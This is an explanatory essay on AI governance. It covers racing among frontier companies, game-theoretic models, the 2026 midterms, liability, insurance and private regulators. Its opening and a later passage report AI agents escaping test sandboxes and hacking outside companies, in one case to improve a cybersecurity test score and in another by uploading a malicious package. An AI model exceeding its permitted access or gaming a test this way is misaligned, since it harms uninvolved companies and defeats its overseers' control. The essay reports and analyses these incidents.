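Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

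Years earlier, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had imagined something similar. In a scenario that Barnett quotes, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert thought this reaction implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, but an accident with a new and poorly understood technology would make them fear worse ones.

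Later events have fit Schubert's view better. In November, ABC News was still reporting growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents. By then, Trump had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact he signed with them in September. The pact came soon after the incidents but also five weeks before an election, so the incidents may not have been the only reason for it.

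### AI in the midterms

On 3 November, voters decided 41 local contests about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40 of them, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

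Polls seem to disagree about how much AI mattered in the national vote. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. The difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still rank it behind prices, corruption and Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue.

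Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) has evidence that looks stronger. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats in the results available the next day, 13 had records in favour of rapid AI adoption. But Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and Democrats won a huge victory that year, so many of the defeated Republicans would have had such records even if no voter had cared about AI. The same problem affects the evidence from the losses of candidates backed by industry money. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) seems right that AI did not decide most people's votes, outside certain local races and ballot measures.

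Politicians may nevertheless behave as if it did. By Gage's count, super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums, spent $72.3 million on AI politics. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and their opponents spent $27.9 million. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money now that its largest group has lost the only competitive race it entered.

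Voters' concerns also differed from those in the 2023 letters. Voters talked about electricity bills, water and jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that people weren't angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was "less and less in their control". A ban on local data centres doesn't require anyone to test a model, but it could constrain AI companies more than many safety rules would. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned American expansion.

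### Which turns produced binding law

Attention and legislation followed quite different schedules.

| Period | Binding on frontier companies | Not binding |
|---|---|---|
| Rise, 2023–24 | Biden's reporting duty, until January 2025; the EU AI Act | G7 code of conduct; Bletchley declaration; Seoul commitments |
| Retreat, 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53; New York's law on frontier models; South Korea's framework law | Paris summit statement; US AI Action Plan |
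| Return, 2026 | No US federal law | June order on cyber capabilities; September pact with companies |

Much of the binding law arrived while national leaders were least interested in the subject, partly because legislation is slow. The EU's 2023 deal on general-purpose models imposed no duties until August 2025, six months after the Paris summit. The American laws came from states, whose legislators don't have to follow changes in federal priorities. The law firm Pillsbury says California and New York have passed a series of laws on frontier models.

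Trump tried to reverse this trend in December 2025 with an order against state AI rules. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those rules in court, and the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress has also considered preemption, which means overriding state laws with a national one.

Executive orders are much faster than statutes. Trump signed the June order eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. But a president can cancel an order quickly, and Biden's lasted less than 15 months. Companies therefore have good reason to take a statute more seriously when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

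### How Barnett's prediction has done

Barnett was right that governments would notice the danger before a catastrophe. In 2023 and again in 2026, leaders reacted to what they could see models doing. This counts against the view that AI would stay almost invisible until it was too late to act.

Barnett also predicted that rules would get stricter as capabilities grew. That has held reasonably well for the EU and California, but the opposite happened in Washington. Frontier companies had fewer federal duties in June 2026, when a model could find flaws in every major operating system, than in October 2023. His main worry was that governments would rush into badly designed rules. He cited a 1998 American copyright law that may have discouraged computer security research. So far, federal AI policy has suffered more from a lack of lasting rules than from rushed ones.

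Harrison Durland, replying to Barnett in 2023, feared that action would "get delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks". That describes American policy since then fairly well. Officials never completed the 2024 reporting rule, the 90 days of access became 30, and the order that survived covers hacking but not loss of control. Durland also wanted someone to work out how often political talk about a danger leads to action. Without that base rate, it was easy to read too much into the activity of 2023, and it would be just as easy with late 2026, when the British prime minister proposed an international compact on human control of AI and the American and Chinese presidents discussed guardrails.

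Barnett's most precise forecast, which is still open, gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Examples included testing a model in a realistic simulation and having a separate "lie detector" model check its answers. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. That would make Barnett's forecast much more likely to come true, although Trump would still have to sign the bill and officials would have to write tests that a deceptive model can't pass.

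## The case that only governments can restrain commercial competition over AI

A law that makes companies test their most powerful models is based on the assumption that they would otherwise test too little. Proponents argue that competition leads even sensible people at frontier companies to take risks that none of them would choose if they could all decide together, and that only a government can change this.

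### How competition becomes dangerous

Safety work takes time. If a company finds that its new model can write working malware, its staff have to measure the problem, train safeguards and then try to break them. The company earns nothing from the model in the meantime, and as Bengio and colleagues note, customers may go to a less cautious competitor.

In most markets, a company that is a month late loses roughly a month's sales. An AI company may lose much more, because companies now use their models to build the next ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this use of models was the main reason progress had sped up so much since the summer. If he is right, a small lead can grow into a large one. Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to cut safety work because they may lose the lead if they delay.

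Much of the harm is an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Neither company had any part in deciding how to secure the test.

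Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital, for example, the patients suffer and nobody may ever learn which model the criminal used.

The externality and the race are separate problems. A company with no rivals would still have too little reason to protect strangers, and companies could still race even if every disaster hurt only the companies themselves.

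### Why haste pays

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost each of them 400 no matter who caused it. If both companies are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of disaster is 2%, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 400 = 42. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time, but the risk rises to 8%. If both are hasty, each again wins half the time, but the risk is 15%. The table shows a company's expected payoff in each case.

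| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 42 | −12 |
| Company is hasty | 48 | −10 |

By hurrying, a company gains 6 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival also hurries. Each company therefore does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and end up with −10 each when they could have had 42 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

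A government can reverse the result by making the expected fine for haste greater than 6. The expected fine is the actual fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If officials detect haste a quarter of the time, the actual fine must exceed 24, and if they detect it one time in twenty, it must exceed 120, which is more than the whole prize. A government that knows little about what happens inside companies therefore needs fines so large that it may not be able to collect them.

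An expected fine of 4 is too small. A company no longer gains by hurrying if its rival hurries too, but it still gains if its rival is careful. The likely result is that one company hurries while the other stays careful and usually loses. The risk falls from 15% to 8%, but the careful company bears most of the burden.

The dilemma also disappears if a disaster would cost each company more than 500, because each would then do better by being careful, whatever its rival did, even without a fine. So a lot depends on how much the companies think they would lose in a disaster, and a company can't lose more than everything it has.

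An agreement between companies can end a race, but it gives them no reason to count harm to outsiders. Suppose the same disaster would also cost everyone else 10,000, and two careful companies could cut the risk from 2% to 1% with another round of tests that costs each of them 10. The tests would reduce each company's expected loss by only 4, so the companies would skip them even if they trusted each other completely and could sign a binding agreement. Yet the tests would have reduced the public's expected loss by 100.

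### *Racing to the Precipice*

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

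Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, makes a tiny cut in its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would have won one time in n without the cut, and in those cases the cut makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that comes to more than 1, the team chooses full safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

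Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

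Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because nobody can see a close rival. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to stop the second team from competing. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of full precautions, while a leader that is 1 ahead can take all of them.

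These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose once and can't react to each other. The disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, and people outside the race don't appear. Later theory gives some support to the finding about the number of teams. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. This conflicts with governments' usual preference for more competitors in a market. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but a merged company would also have more power.

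### Can companies slow down by themselves?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard.

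In one model, two companies keep developing a technology until they choose to stop for good. Continuing raises a company's profits but risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race never goes past a certain point. A company left racing alone at that point would rather stop too, so whichever company stops first can count on the other to follow.

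The companies may fail to stop if they can't observe each other well. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. A company also has little reason to stop if it thinks its rival probably never will. But at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

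*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that the danger depends on how far the leading AI model is ahead of that research. The companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing flat out is no longer stable, but pacing is. In between, both are stable, so the companies may race simply because each expects the other to. Pacing is also harder if companies can hide their newest models for a while, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

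This is a serious challenge to the claim that *only* governments can restrain the race, because self-interest may restrain companies if the danger is great enough and they can see each other's progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that companies may race however large the shared catastrophe. Much seems to depend on whether a company believes that holding back would prevent the catastrophe. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, the company has no safety reason to let the rival go first.

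Even the hopeful result covers only disasters that hurt the companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies try to protect their own profits, so they have a strong incentive to avoid extinction but very little to avoid a wave of fraud that leaves those profits intact.

Openness between competitors also seems to be harmful in Armstrong's model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams can respond to what they learn about each other only by taking more risk, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reward a rival's restraint with their own. Confidential reports to a government might bring some of the benefit with less of the danger, because officials would learn who was hurrying without telling the leader how close its rival was.

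There is a little evidence from real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People playing a game may behave differently from company directors, who have lawyers and shareholders, but the pattern is what the argument predicts.

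Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel about 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. This risk tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but only about 7% if companies and governments made pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar amount but was still 12%.

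The survey deliberately left "pragmatic" measures vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and no one asked them which would work. The experts may think the race is unusually easy to fix, but their answers don't establish that. Saeri and colleagues also worry that developers and governments could fail together, because competition tempts companies to lobby for weaker rules.

### What a state has that companies lack

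In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) reported. The signatories said no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". They turned to a government because states have several powers that companies don't.

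| What a state has | The nearest thing companies have |
|---|---|
| Rules that bind every company in its territory, including new ones | Contracts and pledges that bind only those who sign |
| Power to compel disclosure, with penalties for lying | Requests that a rival can refuse |
| Lawful force, such as searching offices or shutting down a data centre | Lawsuits, or refusing to do business |
| Intelligence services that can find out what companies and foreign states conceal | Security teams and public information |
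| Treaties with other states | Agreements with foreign companies |
| A public mandate, which voters can withdraw | Authority from owners and boards |

Binding rules and compelled disclosure matter most for the race itself. They correspond to the fine and the chance of detection in the arithmetic above, and each has little effect without the other. Amodei wants each frontier company to let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Without such penalties, an evaluator with good access raises the chance of detection, but the fine stays at zero and the company risks only embarrassment.

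Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, has based his case for the state on legitimacy and secret knowledge. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), published by the UK government, he said that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in 2026 in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story carried by The Star. He called that "the job of democratic institutions".

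Sunak, who now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, holds a more moderate position than those quotations suggest. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons* hosted by Microsoft's Brad Smith, he said the testing body should at least have links to government, because the security services know things that private actors don't. But he was proud of having passed no new AI law, and he had told companies that AISI was not a regulator. He thought this helped persuade them to hand over their models. After Mythos, he said governments probably couldn't keep dealing with such models case by case. He wanted a threshold above which developers submit their models to an expert body.

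His record shows that governments can learn quite a lot through cooperation, but not that they can restrain a company that would rather not cooperate, which is the situation the race argument is about.

### Why companies can't simply agree

If all the companies would prefer a slower race, they could try to agree on one, but competition law (antitrust law in the United States) makes this risky. It forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or divide up a market, and it restricts the sensitive information they may share, because customers usually lose from such deals. If several companies promised each other not to release a stronger model before the spring, a judge could see this as an agreement to withhold a better product.

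In the EU, Article 101 of the founding treaty prohibits anti-competitive agreements but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the restriction. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines forms of cooperation on AI safety that might conflict with this rule and suggests ways to reduce the tension.

American companies already face legal risk when they cooperate. Days after Amodei published his essay in September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports only an accusation, but even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious. Lawfare warned that fear of enforcement alone can deter companies from cooperating, and suggested that Congress could copy an existing exemption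 for sharing cybersecurity information.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for something much broader, an antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

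The suspicion is reasonable, because a cartel and a safety agreement could look almost identical from outside. Both would delay new products and would probably increase profits. The companies may also need less than they asked for. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than agreeing on a release date. Felstead (2026) sees more legal danger in the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised.

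Competition law therefore only partly supports the case for government, because governments created the obstacle and could remove it by granting an exemption. But companies with an exemption would still have to catch cheats among themselves, and their agreement wouldn't bind a newcomer that refused to join. The companies would also choose the level of risk that suited them, which in the example above meant skipping tests that the public badly needed. A statutory limit on every company avoids much of the legal difficulty, since companies can obey a law without making a deal with each other.

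### When does safety sell?

The race argument depends on careful companies losing business, but Amodei thinks they can also win it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and sometimes customers, and their rivals then copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this.

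This is one executive's account of his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible. Good researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety. Customers also care when a failure would hurt them. A bank choosing between two AI agents will want the one that doesn't delete its records. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, since the bank gets almost none of the benefit. So commercial demand for safety should be weakest when the victims would be outsiders rather than customers.

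An accident can change this if it harms the company as well as outsiders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own training. But companies can't rely on getting a harmless warning that is still serious enough to frighten them.

Even Amodei, one of the main believers in a race to the top, doesn't think the market is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, as well as speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.

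### When can a leader afford to be careful?

A company that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to make its AI safer. In Armstrong's model, a company with a big enough lead can take full precautions even when enmity between competitors is at its maximum. Anthropic had some room to do this when it held back Mythos in April 2026, though other developers seemed likely to catch up within months.

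However, a company with a lead doesn't have to use it for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A lead also shrinks while the company tests its models, because its rivals keep working. When the best models are as close in capability as they were in 2026, and some competitors are beyond any one government's reach, a leader that delays for long will probably fall behind unless a rule slows the others too.

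The company just behind the leader may need restraining even more than the leader does. It has the most to gain from a shortcut, and participants who fell behind in the race experiment were more inclined to take one. A law that covers only the most capable model on the market would not apply to this company until it had caught up.

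## The case for relying on companies, markets and existing law

Even if competition makes AI companies careless, government rules could do more harm than the carelessness. Some people who take this view want hardly any new law, while others would have the state license private bodies to oversee the companies. They all doubt that officials can work out in advance which precautions an unfamiliar technology needs.

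### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, comes closest to arguing that governments should leave companies alone. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues for permissionless innovation, a general freedom to research and develop AI without first asking officials for permission. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which regulators generally hold a technology back until they approve it.

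Thierer worries that companies would learn less under a permit system. They discover what is wrong with a product partly by building it, watching it fail and trying again, and permits give them fewer chances to do so. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that never appear. If a rule delays a new medicine by two years, the patients who die in the meantime won't know that the rule played a part. Thierer also thinks sweeping controls could increase existential risk, since they might block technologies that protect people from other dangers.

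He doesn't want criminals to escape the law, and fraud is still a crime when someone commits it with an AI agent. He would add "soft law", meaning informal norms, standards and agreements. He also accepts that some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by the police, may need stricter limits.

But existing law mostly acts after the harm is done. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and is sceptical of regulation, gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If people use AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have to investigate 10,000 cases, while the developer may have little duty to prevent more. Trial and error also works only if people can recover from the errors, so it suits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice much better than one that helps someone make a pathogen.

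### Reactors, the internet and home taping

Thierer's case depends a lot on history, and nuclear power is his side's best example. He quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear and several other technologies. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) don't share Thierer's conclusions about AI, but they agree that over-regulation of nuclear power arguably did great damage. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

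Regulation was only one reason reactors became expensive. American utilities were already cancelling orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity slowed. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet it seems to have built them at falling cost for decades. Still, the example shows that a safety rule can kill people if it blocks something safer than what they already use. That is a serious argument against slow approval of medical AI or self-driving cars. The argument is weaker against a rule that makes a few frontier companies test their models for hacking abilities, because a month of testing is a much smaller burden than a decade of reactor licensing.

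The early internet is the usual example of successful restraint, and Winter and Bullock think the American government's hands-off approach looks good in hindsight. But internet companies didn't grow under existing law alone, because in 1996 Congress gave websites a special immunity from most lawsuits over what their users post. The early internet also couldn't do much physical damage. And software makers have mostly escaped liability for security flaws, which may be part of the reason Anthropic's Mythos found so many of them in 2026.

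The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a smaller case but a better analogy. Congress worried that people would make perfect digital copies of music, so it required digital recorders to block copies of copies and charged their makers a royalty. The Act didn't cover ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music instead, and in 1999 a court decided that it didn't cover an early MP3 player either.

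A compute threshold could fail in the same way, because it also ties a legal duty to a technical feature that may stop mattering. Ball argues that this has already begun, since many thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier but owed their strength to later refinement. He would regulate the company instead, perhaps based on its research spending, so that the rule covers whatever it builds next. The 1992 Act's obsolescence is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but it did little damage, so it is a weak reason to have no statute.

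In response to calls for laissez-faire, Winter and Bullock argue that if AI becomes as important militarily as nuclear fission, some regulation is inevitable, and governments should prepare for it. They point out that few people think private citizens should be free to buy nuclear warheads, however badly governments handled nuclear power.

This works against the claim that AI needs no new rules at all, but Thierer doesn't go that far. It doesn't help much in choosing the rules. A warhead has one use, but millions of people use the same AI model to write emails, so a government can't keep the technology to itself without losing most of the benefit. Winter and Bullock also think that support for laissez-faire usually depends on doubting that AI will become that powerful. Ball is an exception. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20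 years at 80–90% but still opposed ambitious early regulation because nobody yet knew what form the technology would take.

### Making companies pay for harm

Lawfare explains that tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, already applies to frontier developers. It can also give some force to voluntary standards. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common in the industry. A jury could therefore find a company negligent for ignoring a NIST guideline, even if all its competitors also ignored it.

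Liability gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would cut the expected damage from $100 million a year to $50 million. A company that has to pay for all the damage will therefore buy the safeguard, even if no official knows it exists.

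Now suppose the company has only $4 billion. It can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard saves it an expected $20 million, less than the $30 million the safeguard costs. A richer company may also skip the safeguard if victims often can't prove their case. If they succeed only half the time, the safeguard saves the company an expected $25 million, which is still less than it costs.

Liability is likely to be hard to prove. Under the current American rule, as described in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers pay only if they neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. For a new kind of model, there may be no such precaution. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) adds that several companies in different countries may have contributed to one system. If a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model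 and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local firm, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes anything.

One remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Victims then don't have to prove carelessness, but they still have to show that the model caused the harm.

Ball has almost the opposite complaint, that liability could make developers pay for too much. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will be a similar platform for nearly everything people do. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money, which would often be the model's developer, however little it contributed to the harm. The tort system is also wasteful, since only about half the money from cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

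The comparison with a phone company is weaker than it looks, because a phone company can't easily tell which of its callers are criminals, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people trying to get around the refusals. Ball himself notes that many of the platforms with this protection are in some of the most heavily regulated industries in America.

### Insurance

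A law could require the company in the example to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. The insurer would expect to pay out $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. If the premium reflects that difference, the safeguard saves the company more than the $30 million it costs, even though the company could never have paid for the disaster itself.

Insurers can also take account of benefits that their customers ignore. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a homeowner who makes their house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has little reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood has a reason to.

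Insurance encourages companies to adopt safeguards only if insurers can tell whether those safeguards work. If they can't, they will charge the same premium either way, and a company saves money by going without the safeguard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls this lack of information the most fundamental failure in the market for AI cover. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to check their customers' defences, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it.

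For now, some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. These are mostly ordinary mistakes, such as the false search results over which Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for $110 million. That sum is tiny compared with the damage from the disasters that worry governments.

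For larger losses, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in return for regular interest from the developer, which can draw on the money if a defined disaster happens. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making frontier companies share the cost of a disaster that one of them can't pay for. Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

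None of these mechanisms can cover the largest losses. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a pandemic that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion. No frontier company or insurer could pay that, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Tran notes that governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents. If they did the same for AI, taxpayers would carry part of the risk, and officials would again need to know whether the companies were being careful. Ball told Wiblin that one could definitely believe markets, insurance and liability would not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes.

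### Ball's private governance

Private governance means oversight of companies by private auditors, insurers or standard-setters, with or without a state licence. In Ball's version, a public commission licenses several private bodies, and a frontier company can choose to join one. The body sets safety and security standards and audits the company once a year. In return, nobody can sue the company in tort for harm its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* that the company can leave at any time but then loses this protection.

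The protection doesn't apply to a company that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to harm from the company's own use of its models. Under Ball's rules, OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach.

Ball prefers private bodies to a single public regulator partly because he thinks they would adopt new technology faster, including AI that helps with auditing, and would be easier to fund. Congress has often supported controls on exporting AI chips, for example, but has never given the office that enforces them enough money. He also expects teachers, lawyers and doctors to lobby a central regulator for rules that protect their jobs from AI. Such capture by other industries worries him at least as much as the usual kind of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

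In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht points out that companies would have too little reason to join Ball's scheme without an unreasonable threat of liability. Anyone who wanted the scheme to work would therefore have a reason to oppose sensible reforms of liability law. A voluntary scheme is also a poor answer to the race described earlier, because the company most willing to stay out is probably one that is struggling to catch up and has few assets to lose in court.

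Ball supports some binding rules. He opposed a California bill on frontier models in 2024 but supported another, Senate Bill 53, a year later. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require transparency about frontier systems and strengthen the role of judge-made law. It would also set a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules.

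### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his scheme from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would oversee. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but that industry lacks the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They propose that elected governments choose the outcomes and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them.

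Suppose a government decides that frontier models must almost never give novices useful help with making a pathogen. A private regulator must show that its methods can achieve this to get a licence. Every frontier company must then hire a licensed regulator, which might write requirements, run automated tests on the company's models and impose penalties for failures. The company can switch to another licensed regulator that is cheaper or less disruptive. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that misses the target.

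Companies can't opt out of this scheme, as they can with Ball's. The government sets the level of safety, and the regulators are supposed to compete on the cost and convenience of reaching it, not on safety itself, as Hadfield and Clark made clear in an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). One regulator could work in many countries with a licence from each, which might be easier than getting the countries to agree on identical rules.

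American lawmakers have started to use the idea, usually calling the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut law from 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certificates help a company in court but don't fully protect it. A Californian bill closer to Ball's scheme failed the same year. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which makes it more demanding than the September pact between companies and the White House. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

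### Who checks the private regulators?

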